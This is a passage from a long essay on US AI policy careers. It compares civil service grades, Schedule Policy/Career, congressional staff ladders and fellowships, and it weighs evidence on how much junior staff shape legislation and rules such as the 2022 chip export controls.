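Schedule Policy/Career goes further for officials who influence policy. OPM estimated that it might cover 50,000 posts, about 2 per cent of the federal workforce. Trump ordered the first transfer on 3 June 2026. It moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, according to FedManager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. Roughly 97 per cent of these positions are at GS-15 level or above, and most of the rest are GS-13 and GS-14 posts in the Office of Management and Budget.

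A new analyst at Commerce is very unlikely to be in Schedule Policy/Career, but her division chief may be. Promotion used to bring more authority and better pay with the same legal protection, but some policy officials now lose that protection when they are promoted to GS-15. Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* that the order's appendix lists the affected positions by agency, so a candidate can ask whether a particular post is on it before accepting.

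Employees in the new category cannot appeal a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to McKenzie's science policy news article *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (2026). They can't challenge the reclassification either. They can still go to a federal district court if they think a disciplinary decision involved discrimination or retaliation, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). But agencies themselves now investigate claims of retaliation against whistleblowers in these posts, which the independent Office of Special Counsel used to do.

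The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* partly compensates for these drawbacks by requiring agencies to fill the posts on merit, without regard to party, and to set aside a separate pool of bonuses for the people in them.

The category may not last until today's applicants reach senior grades. An analyst who becomes a GS-15 in 2037 will do so after three more presidential elections. President Biden revoked an earlier version, Schedule F, three months after President Trump created it in October 2020. Unions and an environmental employees' group are also challenging the current rule in court, according to *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank.

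### The argument over easier removal

The administration defends the change as a matter of democratic control, because an elected president can carry out his programme only through officials in the departments. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025) accepts that most federal employees do their jobs faithfully, but argues that many use their positions to advance their own policy preferences, and that long removal procedures protect those who do. An official quoted in E&E News' *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* said the change would help Republican and Democratic administrations equally.

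The president's order also cites evidence that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. Removal may be easier than they think, but a supervisor who expects to fail probably won't try. The evidence is weaker support for this particular remedy, because the new category covers only 8,000 people, about 0.4 per cent of the workforce, and does nothing about poor performers in jobs with no influence on policy.

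Critics fear that presidents will use the power against people who give unwelcome advice. Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, said it could lead to loyal supporters replacing experts, according to KIOS's *It's about to get easier for Trump to fire federal workers* (2026), a National Public Radio story. About 94 per cent of the more than 40,000 public comments on the proposal opposed it. This shows strong organised opposition, but it doesn't measure wider public opinion, because people who write to OPM about personnel rules are not a representative sample.

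Kupor replies that officials remain free to disagree with the president's priorities, and risk dismissal only if they try to thwart them. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply. If the White House wanted to loosen controls on chip exports, and a GS-15 official at the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for another month to study how a foreign army might use the chips, her superiors could see this as careful work or as obstruction. An official with appeal rights could ask an outside body to judge, but for those in Schedule Policy/Career the agency itself usually decides.

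#### Why anyone becomes an expert

*Slackers and Zealots* (2007), by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, presents a mathematical model of why officials invest in expertise. The model has two kinds of official: "zealots", who care about what the policy is, and "slackers", who care only about their pay and how hard they have to work. Expertise takes effort to acquire and is useful mainly in the official's current field of government work. Civil service pay depends on the post, not the holder's expertise, so slackers have no reason to make the effort.

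In the model, zealots, the officials with strong policy views, become experts only if they expect enough influence to make the effort worthwhile. The legislature can give them that influence by leaving some decisions to their judgement, but they also have to stay in the job long enough to use it. Job security therefore encourages expertise. Because the officials who become experts are the ones with strong views, the legislature gets better-informed policy that leans towards what they want, and it can't have a civil service that is both expert and perfectly neutral.

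An invented example shows how much job security can matter. Suppose that learning the chip export system takes an official 3 units of effort, and that each of the next six years in the post gives her 1 unit of satisfaction from better policy. If she has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the post each year, the expected benefit is about 5 units, so the effort is worthwhile. At 70 per cent, the benefit is only about 2.1 units, which is less than the effort required.

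The model supports OPM's complaint that officials with secure jobs pursue their own policy goals, and people who join the government to make AI safer are zealots in this sense. But it also implies that making officials easier to remove will discourage them from learning difficult subjects. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large either effect is in a real agency.

It also fits some AI jobs better than others. A federal export licensing expert's knowledge is most valuable inside the Bureau of Industry and Security, so she loses a lot if she is dismissed. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities could use the same skills at an AI company, often for more money. Weaker job protection would probably discourage the tester less from learning her field, though it might lead her to leave sooner.

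### Whether to avoid a junior civil service job

80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it takes a long time to reach a senior post, though it gives no figure. It makes exceptions for people who are already relatively senior civil servants or who have a lot of relevant career capital from outside government.

The grade rules partly support the advice. Rising from GS-7 to GS-15 takes at least six years, few people do it that fast, and even a GS-15 usually works for an appointee who makes the final decision. But the alternatives also take years. Suppose two people finish a policy master's in 2027. One joins Commerce at GS-9 and could reach GS-13 in 2030 if her post has a good career ladder. The other spends five years at a think tank and enters at GS-13 in 2032. The first could take two years longer than planned and still reach GS-13 in the same year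 as the second.

The outsider's advantage is mostly that she has more options. During those five years she can publish under her own name, move to Congress or an AI company, and become known to people who might later choose appointees. A junior civil servant has less freedom to do these things, and the rules on outside activities limit her public political work. For someone who wants to become an appointee, the think tank is probably the better place to start.

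The advice is less convincing for people who want a career post for its own sake. Someone who hopes to manage export licensing needs to know how the agency works, and may learn that faster inside it. A GS-9 job on a small team that drafts chip rules, with a ladder to GS-13, is also better than a vague plan to gain career capital elsewhere. The warning applies most to jobs like a GS-7 post processing routine paperwork, with no promotion potential above GS-9. An applicant can usually tell the two kinds of job apart by checking the promotion potential listed in the vacancy notice and asking in the interview what the last person in the job went on to do.

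## Congressional staff careers and policy fellowships

A federal analyst has needed at least six years to climb from GS-7 to GS-15, but Congress has no grades and no minimum wait between promotions. *The US AI policy landscape* claims that a strong performer could go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. Pay records suggest that this is realistic for legislative assistants, who each advise one member on several subjects, but optimistic for the committee staff who do most of the drafting. Congressional jobs are much less secure than most in the civil service.

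### From intern to legislative director

Most staff work in a member's personal office, where the policy jobs form a fairly standard ladder.

| Job | Typical work | Median years in the job so far, House | Senate | Median pay, House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Answers phones, sorts mail, takes notes at hearings | A few months | A few months | Usually a stipend | Usually a stipend |
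| Staff assistant | Runs the front desk, arranges tours, supervises interns | 0.9 | 0.9 | $61,600 | $58,200 |
| Legislative correspondent | Researches and drafts replies to constituents' letters, helps the legislative assistants | 0.8 | 1.0 | $62,900 | $68,600 |
| Legislative assistant | Covers several policy areas, meets lobbyists, drafts amendments, advises the member on votes | 1.2 | 1.5 | $80,100 | $93,100 |
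| Legislative director | Supervises the policy staff and decides which bills get the office's time | 1.7 | 2.1 | $122,700 | $176,800 |
| Chief of staff | Runs the whole office | 2.8 | 2.5 | $190,000 | $227,900 |

The tenure figures come from a Congressional Research Service (CRS) study of House pay records for 2006 to 2016 and its companion study of the Senate. The pay figures are for 2025, in 2026 dollars, and come from CRS's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and its Senate counterpart.

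New staff will probably earn less than these medians, which include bonuses and cover only people who kept the same title all year. That leaves out recent hires and anyone promoted quickly. The legal minimum for House staff is $45,000. Still, these jobs' reputation for very low pay is partly out of date. After inflation, the median House staff assistant earned 34 per cent more in 2025 than in 2016, and the median legislative assistant earned 18 per cent more, while General Schedule salaries in Washington fell slightly. A staff assistant now earns a little more than a new GS-7 analyst in Washington.

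The first promotion, from staff assistant to legislative correspondent, brings more interesting work, but in the House it raises pay by only about $1,300. The big raise comes with promotion to legislative director, especially in the Senate, where the median salary for that job is $54,000 higher than in the House.

Legislative assistants get responsibility early but can seldom specialise. One who covers technology might also cover health, education and transport. If her member sits on the agriculture committee, she could spend the week of a major AI hearing working on crop insurance. *The US AI policy landscape* calls such portfolios "mile-wide", and they are a drawback for someone who took the job to work on AI. A member who sits on a relevant committee or has sponsored AI bills is a much better employer for that person than a more famous member who has done neither.

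### Committee staff

Committees have fewer junior jobs and pay better. The table below shows House committee staff tenure for 2006 to 2016 and pay for 2025. Both sets of figures come from the Congressional Research Service, with pay taken from its latest committee study.

| Job | Typical work | Median years in the job so far | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Organises hearings and handles paperwork | 1.9 | $69,900 |
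| Professional staff member | Plans hearings, questions agencies, negotiates the text of bills | 2.0 | $129,500 |
| Counsel | Does similar work and checks the law | 1.8 | $149,700 |
| Senior professional staff member | Leads on a subject such as AI | 1.7 | $174,700 |
| Subcommittee staff director | Runs the agenda of one subcommittee | 1.3 | $197,000 |
| Staff director | Hires the staff and runs the committee for its chair | 2.7 | $228,000 |

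Professional staff members on Senate committees earned a median of $111,400 in fiscal 2024, in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is well above what a legislative assistant earns in either chamber. The higher pay and the chance to specialise help explain why competition for committee jobs is so strong. The pay samples are very small, however, so individual figures can swing widely. Median pay for staff titled "minority professional staff member", for example, apparently fell by 22 per cent in a single year, to $103,700.

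### Testing the two-to-three-year claim

The tenure figures show how long people had held a job on 31 March of each year, not how long they eventually stayed. If every legislative correspondent stayed exactly two years, with start dates spread evenly, the median on any given day would be one year, half the true length. But stays vary, and someone who stays for six years appears in six annual counts, while someone who leaves after eight months may appear in none, which pushes the median up.

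Adding up the medians therefore gives a rough low estimate of the time it takes to reach a senior position, and doubling them gives a rough high one. The table below starts from the first day as a staff assistant and assumes the person gets every promotion.

| Job reached | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative assistant | 1.7 to 3.4 years | 1.9 to 3.8 years |
| Legislative director | 2.9 to 5.8 years | 3.4 to 6.8 years |

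Two to three years is about right for reaching "an influential policy role" if that means legislative assistant, even with an internship of a few months first. Only the fastest people would become legislative director in that time. A professional staff job on a committee probably takes about as long to reach as legislative director, since many people work as a legislative assistant first.

A graduate who starts as a House staff assistant in September 2027 could expect to become a legislative assistant between mid-2029 and early 2031. A classmate who joined the Commerce Department at GS-7 the same month could reach GS-11 in September 2029 at the earliest. In 2029 the House staffer might be advising a member of Congress directly, while the Commerce employee would probably have several layers of managers between her and the appointee who makes the decisions.

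Survey evidence also suggests that people get policy portfolios early. LegBranch's *New Report Congressional Brain Drain* summarises a study by the think tank New America, which found that most staff with policy portfolios had only one or two years' experience in Congress. The summary is loosely worded, because it also says that about a third had served less than one full two-year Congress, but inexperience is common by either measure. About 60 per cent of all staff were under 35.

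These figures don't show how many people who start as staff assistants ever become legislative assistants. The tenure studies track time in a job rather than whole careers, so people who left Congress after a year without promotion appear only as short stays. The data are also a decade old, and the survey behind the New America study dates from 2017, according to R Street Institute's *Congressional Brain Drain*. The two-to-three-year figure probably reflects the experience of people who did well.

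Many senior congressional staff have worked in Congress for more than a decade. Spectrum News 13's *Staffers fed up with dysfunction on Capitol Hill* (2024) describes a survey in which 55 per cent of respondents had worked for Congress for more than ten years, and about three-quarters held senior posts such as chief of staff or committee staff director. Only 138 of more than 2,700 people replied, and those with long careers may have been more willing to answer. But the result fits a pattern in which staff reach mid-level posts quickly and most then leave.

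### Why so many staff leave

The average staffer in the New America study had spent 3.1 years in Congress. About 65 per cent planned to leave within five years, and 43 per cent by the end of the Congress then in session, though some may have stayed longer than they planned. The U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019) found that staff had spent an average of 3.1 years in their current position alone, which implies longer careers overall. Nearly half of the staff in that study worked outside Washington, where many help constituents and tend to stay longer.

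Turnover has been worse since then, at least for a time. In one recent year, apparently 2021, House staff left at the highest rate since at least 2001, Wilkins reports in *Staff Departures Hit Two-Decade High as Congress Seeks Fixes*, using data from LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff.

The usual explanation for why staff leave is money and working conditions. New America's *Overworked and Underpaid* blames low pay and hours that are hard to combine with a family. Staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and votes can run late into the night. The Niskanen Center, another think tank, notes that many staff leave for lobbying jobs that can pay three times as much.

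*Polarization and the Ties That Bind* (Brant, 2024) instead found that political polarisation, rather than low pay, made staff more likely to leave, because it made them less satisfied with their work. The study used interviews and a survey of staff who served in 2017 and 2018. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person may decide to quit because legislation isn't passing and then choose a lobbying firm because it pays well. If Brant is right, though, the recent pay rises will retain fewer people than Congress hopes.

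High turnover helps an ambitious newcomer because each departure opens a job above her. But her boss may leave before teaching her much, and the staff she negotiates with in other offices keep changing. A few years in Congress can still be useful to people who then leave. *The US AI policy landscape* argues that three years as a congressional staffer often signals more practical knowledge of policy and politics than three years at a think tank.

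### Elections, retirements and the party label

A staffer's job in a personal office depends on one politician. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* reports that in January 2025 the average House member had served 8.6 years and the average senator 11.2. Both averages are well above a two-year stay as a legislative correspondent, but a new member in a closely divided district is a much riskier employer than a senator who has just won a six-year term.

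A member's retirement can disrupt staff careers as much as a defeat. *Average Tenure of House Retirees Is 11 Years* (2026), from the conservative advocacy outlet The Washington Stand, counted 57 House members who had decided by the end of March not to seek re-election. Each may employ up to 18 permanent staff, so their departures put as many as 1,000 jobs at risk before the election. Some of these staff will find work in other offices, and the 24 members running for another post can take a few trusted people with them if they win.

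Staff also become identified with a party, and they rarely switch. Working for a member is the clearest sign of affiliation, but registering with a party or joining a partisan student group can count too. Someone who wants to work with both parties might be better off at a nonpartisan think tank or in an agency.

#### What changes in January 2027

The Democrats' midterm victory will affect jobs most in the House, where the majority normally controls about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget. On a committee that can afford 60 staff, Republicans now employ about 40 and Democrats about 20. In January those numbers will reverse, so about 20 Republicans will lose their jobs and about 20 Democratic posts will open. The Senate usually splits the money more evenly, so fewer jobs will shift between the parties there.

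The change also affects people who keep their jobs. Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where he has proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line and has sponsored legislation to give the government's AI testing centre a basis in law. Cruz's AI staff will no longer decide which witnesses appear or which bills come to a vote, and Cantwell's probably will. It is too early to count reliably how many AI specialists will move.

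For Democrats with some relevant experience, the weeks around the start of the new Congress are probably the best time to apply since 2018, when the party last gained the House. New members also have entire offices to staff. Some of those jobs will go to people who worked on the winning campaigns, a route that 80,000 Hours recommends considering. Republicans who lose committee jobs will compete for jobs in personal offices, think tanks and the administration, so a Republican graduate with no experience faces a harder market than usual.

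### Fellowships that skip the first rungs

A policy fellowship places someone with outside expertise in a government office for a year or two, and another organisation usually pays the fellow. A fellow in Congress often does a legislative assistant's work from the first week, without having spent two or three years answering phones and letters. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy.

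| Programme | Who it is for | Usual length | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships | US citizens with a doctorate, or an engineering master's and three years' work | One year, sometimes renewable in agencies | Congress and agencies |
| TechCongress | People with technical experience, such as engineers and data scientists | About a year | Congress |
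| Horizon Fellowship | People with knowledge of AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology | One year, sometimes two | Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| Presidential Management Fellows | People with a recent graduate degree | Two years | Agencies (closed in 2025) |

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its programme since 1973 and has about 4,000 former fellows, most of whom worked on subjects other than AI. TechCongress has placed more than 100 people since 2016. Horizon is newer and smaller but focuses most closely on AI and related risks. All three kept recruiting after the 2025 cuts, although agencies that are losing staff have less room for fellows. Congressional places look safer because they don't depend on an agency's headcount.

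In February 2025, President Trump ordered OPM to end the Presidential Management Fellows programme, the largest loss for new graduates. For almost fifty years, it recruited people with graduate degrees into agencies and offered many of them permanent jobs afterwards. 80,000 Hours still lists it as a way into the White House, so applicants should check the status of any programme before planning around it. Its closure also weakens the case for a policy master's, since access to the programme was one of the few things the degree reliably provided.

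Comparable acceptance rates for the surviving programmes are hard to find. Cohorts are small, and a programme that receives 500 applications for 20 places would accept 4 per cent, so it would be unwise to rely on getting into any one of them. There is also little independent evidence on how many fellows stay in government. Even a high retention rate would be hard to interpret, because applicants already want policy careers and programmes may count a job at a think tank or company as staying in policy.

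AAAS normally takes applications until about the start of November for fellowships that begin the following September. A scientist who decides on this route in December 2026 would apply in November 2027 and start in September 2028. By that September, someone who became a House staff assistant in January 2027 could be a legislative assistant, on the low estimate above. The fellowship makes most sense for people who already have a doctorate and would find it hard to take an entry-level job answering phones.

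A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. The office doesn't pay its fellows, so to keep one it must find a salary in its own budget. Fellows should ask early whether previous fellows stayed and whether the office expects a vacancy. Those on a committee should also consider what happens if party control changes halfway through their fellowship year.

### The dispute over who pays

The funding of these fellowships has become controversial. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was placing AI fellows in congressional offices and agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long prioritised catastrophic risks from AI and has had financial and personal ties to leading AI companies. Critics argued that a private donor was paying for staff who could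 shape AI law. They feared that these staff would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and towards licensing rules that large companies could afford more easily than small ones.

Horizon replied that its funders do not choose fellows or their placements and that it does not tell fellows which policies to support. Host offices interview candidates, decide whom to take and supervise the fellows' work. Supporters add that Congress badly needs the expertise. The Niskanen Center notes that the typical member's legislative staff has shrunk by a third since the early 1990s, and an office without its own specialist may rely on a company's lobbyist.

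The objection applies to corporate donors as well as to donors who worry about catastrophe. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through AAAS. AAAS said the companies had no part in selecting or placing the fellows. The companies had a direct commercial interest in the laws under discussion, which is arguably a more serious conflict than a philanthropist's views about risk.

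The programmes' replies are fairly convincing on direct control, since a senator who dislikes a fellow's advice can ignore it or end the placement. The replies are less convincing on the choice of candidates, because a funder can influence policy through the expertise it pays for. If a donor pays for 20 people who know about catastrophic misuse and nobody pays for 20 who know about discrimination in hiring, offices will hear more about the first problem even if every fellow is fair. 80,000 Hours recommends these fellowships, but it has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, so its recommendation is not independent evidence that the arrangement works well.

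Disclosure would help by letting other staff and the public see who pays a fellow working on a bill. Congress could also hire its own experts. At the median pay for professional staff on House committees, 20 AI specialists would cost about $2.6 million a year in salaries, roughly a quarter of CAISI's budget.

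## How much junior and mid-level staff influence AI policy

An analyst who needs ten years to become a division chief may affect policy sooner. If she writes a rule's definition of an "advanced chip" and her chief approves it unchanged, she has influenced the rule. The wait for promotion matters less the more often this happens.

Research on Congress suggests that staff have a large effect on how many bills an office produces and probably a smaller effect on how members vote. In AI policy, the people with the best-documented influence were specialists in mid-level or senior advisory posts, not new graduates.

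### Where junior staff get a say

The table below lists the main ways staff influence a decision. The last column is based on judgement, because good figures on how often superiors overrule junior staff are hard to find.

| Task | What the junior person decides | Who can overrule them | How likely that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a bill or rule | Definitions, thresholds and deadlines | Supervisors, lawyers, committee staff, the member or appointee | High for the main provisions, low for technical definitions |
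| Preparing a briefing | Which facts and options a superior sees | The superior, by asking for more | Low |
| Writing hearing questions | What a member has ready to ask a witness | The member, on the spot | High |
| Handling comments from other agencies | How to answer objections to a draft | The other agencies, then the White House | High when agencies disagree |
| Writing guidance on a law | What vague words mean in practice | Agency lawyers, appointees, courts | Low until a company objects |

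Even exact figures would be hard to interpret, because an analyst whose boss accepts 95 per cent of her drafts may be very influential or good at guessing what he wants.

Briefings probably give junior staff the most freedom. For example, a senator with half an hour to prepare for a vote on AI liability might rely on a legislative assistant who has read ten papers and summarises two. He can reject her recommendation, but he can't weigh an argument he has never seen. Staff also shape the guidance that the president's closest advisers give, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, though few people start their careers in the White House.

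Staff have less freedom when other offices have to agree. If the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) circulates a draft chip rule, a junior officer at the State Department may have a few days to comment. BIS will probably accept her correction to its description of Dutch law. But if she objects that the rule will damage relations with the Netherlands, senior officials in the two departments will settle the matter.

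Writing guidance can give a mid-level analyst more power than her grade suggests. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to report "serious incidents" to Commerce, and a GS-13 analyst drafts the guidance explaining that term. If she includes cases in which a model escapes its test environment but harms nobody, companies may have to file dozens of reports instead of two. Her chief and the agency's lawyers will review the draft, and judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. But if no company objects, her interpretation could last for years.

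Junior staff also make more of the decisions when their offices are overworked. *When Military Fellows Replace Hill Staff* (2026), an opinion article, argues that overworked congressional offices let officers on loan from the armed forces write legislation because the officers can deliver it quickly. It considers this a conflict of loyalty because the officers are still in a chain of command that leads to the president. A civilian AI fellow is not in that chain of command, but she can also gain influence by delivering work quickly to an overworked office.

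### Whether staff change what Congress does

In a 1973 book, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that congressional staff had little influence on how members voted, except when the member was new or came from a competitive district. Members often voted the way their staff wanted, but he thought this was mainly because members hired people who agreed with them. In a later edition, he conceded that staff might have more influence than he had suggested.

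Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people in health and transport policy. He concluded that elected politicians and their appointees mostly decide which problems get attention, while staff, civil servants and outside specialists have more say over the possible solutions. Interviews are good evidence of how insiders think policy works, but they can't show what would have happened if someone else had held a particular job.

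#### Bills

The best evidence that staff affect how many bills an office produces comes from House aides who changed offices. If the new office produces more bills after an aide arrives and the old one produces fewer, the aide was probably productive. In *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji (2025) used data on about 2,800 people who moved between 2016 and 2022 to separate the effect of staff from that of members. They estimate that staff account for at least 40 per cent of the gap in bills between offices above and below the median.

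Suppose one office helps to introduce 30 bills and another 10. If the second office had a team as productive as the first's, it would help to introduce about 18, closing 8 of the 20-bill gap. An average team has 13 people, and about a quarter of House personal staff work on legislation, which suggests about three legislative staff per team. If they were responsible for the whole effect, each would account for fewer than three bills, and most bills die in committee.

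The staff share falls to between 20 and 25 per cent for bills that leave committee or pass the House, stages where committee staff and party leaders have more control. The share rises again to roughly 40 per cent for bills that become law, perhaps because getting a bill through the Senate and past the president takes a lot of negotiation.

Output changed in the same quarter as the staff moved, with no sign of a trend beforehand, so it is unlikely that improving offices simply attracted better people. But an office could still decide to write more bills and hire an aide to write them at the same time. Kao and Ji tried to rule this out with another method, which gave a staff share of about 85 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

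The study also found that staff contributed less to legislation after promotion to chief of staff, so influence on legislation doesn't depend on reaching the top of the office. But within an office, one person's work could largely replace another's, so a team can matter a great deal even if each member makes little difference. The study doesn't isolate the most junior staff, since people who changed offices tended to have longer careers and higher pay.

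#### Votes

*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2021) examined members who had employed the same staff between 1997 and 2010. If staff bring their methods and opinions with them, those members should become more alike.

Members of Congress who had shared a chief of staff or legislative director had slightly more similar effectiveness scores, which are based on how far a member's bills progressed and how important those bills were. A typical score is about 1, and a member's score was about 0.04 points higher if the average score of the members they were linked to was one point higher. There was no reliable link when the analysis also counted legislative assistants and other policy staff.

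The pattern for voting was the opposite. Sharing only senior staff had no clear effect, but a small link of about 0.03 appeared once policy staff were included, perhaps because they advise on the hundreds of routine votes that a chief of staff has no time to study. If so, a legislative assistant may have more influence over an obscure amendment on AI procurement than over a famous AI bill.

Members may also hire from offices that already vote as they do. Montgomery and Nyhan checked for this by looking at shared junior administrative staff and, when studying effectiveness, at senior staff whom members would share only in the future. Neither check showed a clear link, but the results were too imprecise to rule out selective hiring. A similar test in the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses found no consistent effect on votes. These methods detect only influence that staff carry between offices,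 so they could miss much of an aide's effect on her own boss.

Staff may have more influence on issues that don't divide the parties. Kao and Ji found that members accounted for most of the left-right differences in the bills their offices wrote, but staff accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences on less partisan issues. How to measure a model's capabilities might be one of those issues, although the study didn't look at AI separately.

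#### Experience and judgement

Experienced staff seem to help some House members much more than others. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) found no statistically significant benefit for the average member between 1997 and 2013. But for a committee chair, about 7.5 more years of combined staff experience was associated with a one-point rise in effectiveness score, equal to the average lawmaker's entire score. For first-term members, five more years was associated with a rise of about 11 per cent, though the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to 21 per cent.

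The study compared members with themselves at other times, so a member's permanent level of ambition can't explain the result. But a chair who plans a major bill may hire veterans because of it. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a study that avoids some of this problem by using the sudden 1995 abolition of legislative service organisations, which had given some members extra staff. But Republicans had just taken control of the House, which also changed many members' prospects.

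Experience doesn't seem to improve every kind of judgement. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies, then compared the answers with opinion estimates based on large surveys. About 91 per cent of respondents underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Their errors tended to follow their own opinions, and people with more years in Congress were no more accurate.

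In another part of the survey, half the respondents saw four statements and half saw five, and each person reported only how many were true of them. The extra statement was that they had developed a new perspective on a policy after talking to a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The average count was 0.45 higher in the group that saw it, which implies that about 45 per cent agreed. The survey had only 101 respondents, a response rate of under 10 per cent, so the margin of error is very large. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't show that the donation changed anyone's mind, because a donor can have a good argument.

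Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed only senior staff and did not measure whether these mistakes affected legislation. But if senior staff misjudge their own voters' views on gun control, a new aide should be very cautious about telling her boss what voters think about AI.

### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Several researchers who had argued for such controls entered government in 2021, many from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Reliable ages for the people below are hard to find, but their posts and careers roughly show how senior they were.

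| Person | Government post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC) from April 2021 | Research on chip supply chains at CSET |
| Tarun Chhabra | Khan's superior at the NSC, as senior director | The Pentagon, the Obama White House and think tanks |
| Jason Matheny | Head of national security at the White House science office, 2021 to 2022 | Head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, then founding director of CSET |

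Only Khan could reasonably be called mid-level, since NSC directors are usually specialists who prepare policy for more senior officials. The other two, Chhabra and Matheny, had the rank to approach an agency head directly. Alan Estevez recalled that they raised the subject with him over breakfast soon after he took over BIS in spring 2022, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*.

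Senior officials also set the direction in public. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and other Chinese companies. So the researchers probably influenced how and when the government acted more than whether it wanted to restrain China's chip industry.

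Career staff at BIS wrote the rule. In *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), the law firm ArentFox Schiff joked that it now understood why the bureau's regulatory policy team had been so hard to reach for two weeks. Outsiders seldom learn these people's names, and it was Estevez who discussed the rule publicly later that month, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

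A technical detail left a gap in the rule, which covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. For a year, until Commerce dropped the data-rate test in October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as useful for AI as the banned ones.

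It is not publicly clear who chose the figure of 600, and senior officials may have discussed it at length. But appointees would normally leave this kind of number to specialists, and it had a large effect on what the policy achieved.

### The AI Action Plan

Dean Ball is probably the best example of someone influencing AI policy quickly. He joined OSTP, the White House science office, in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, MeriTalk reported. In between, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of 103 recommendations for federal AI policy.

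Ball had worked for more than a decade and was not a junior employee, but he had little experience inside the federal government. He had been a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and an adviser to the National Science Foundation, and he wrote a newsletter on AI policy. In a Lawfare podcast, he described his knowledge of the federal government as intermediate and said many concepts were new to him during his four months there.

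Accounts of his role differ slightly. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter", and the interview series Statecraft calls him its organising author. Wexler's *Sriram Krishnan is leaving the White House AI job* (2026) also credits Krishnan, then the senior White House adviser on AI, as a co-author. All could be right, since several people usually write a document of this kind and others revise it.

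President Trump set the plan's purpose in January 2025, three months before Ball arrived, when he ordered it with the stated aim of keeping the United States dominant in AI. He gave the job to his science, AI and national security advisers, who could have deleted any paragraph Ball wrote. They also presumably hired Ball because his published views were close to theirs, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced the plan and how much it reflects their choice of someone who already agreed with them.

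Ball left before most of the work of carrying out the plan began. He said his skills were better suited to public writing and scholarship, ExecutiveGov reported. Lynne Parker, a more senior OSTP official with earlier White House experience, left at about the same time, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on a majority of the recommendations, but much left to do on infrastructure, energy, government purchasing and exports. Carrying out the plan fell largely to lesser-known agency staff.

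After leaving government, Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team that advises the company's leaders on frontier AI policy, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. His career suggests that several years of good public writing can sometimes substitute for several years of promotions, at least when the administration shares the writer's views.

### A law with a known staff negotiator

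Congressional bills don't list the staff who write them, so it is hard to trace an American AI law to a particular aide. Staff influence is easier to trace in the European Union's AI Act. Brando Benifei was one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the law. His adviser Laura Caroli represented him in the technical negotiations, where staff from the Parliament, the national governments and the European Commission agreed on much of the wording.

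The politicians kept the most disputed issues for themselves. Police use of facial recognition and the rules for general-purpose models went to a final session in December 2023 that ran for days. Caroli and her counterparts could settle a definition if all sides accepted it, but they couldn't trade a ban on facial recognition for something else without their superiors' agreement.

### The details superiors leave to others

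80,000 Hours thinks that even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference. A sceptic would say that they decide only what their superiors don't care about. The cases above mostly support the sceptic on the direction of policy. Sullivan wanted a lead over China, Trump wanted American dominance, and the European politicians kept the hard choices for themselves.

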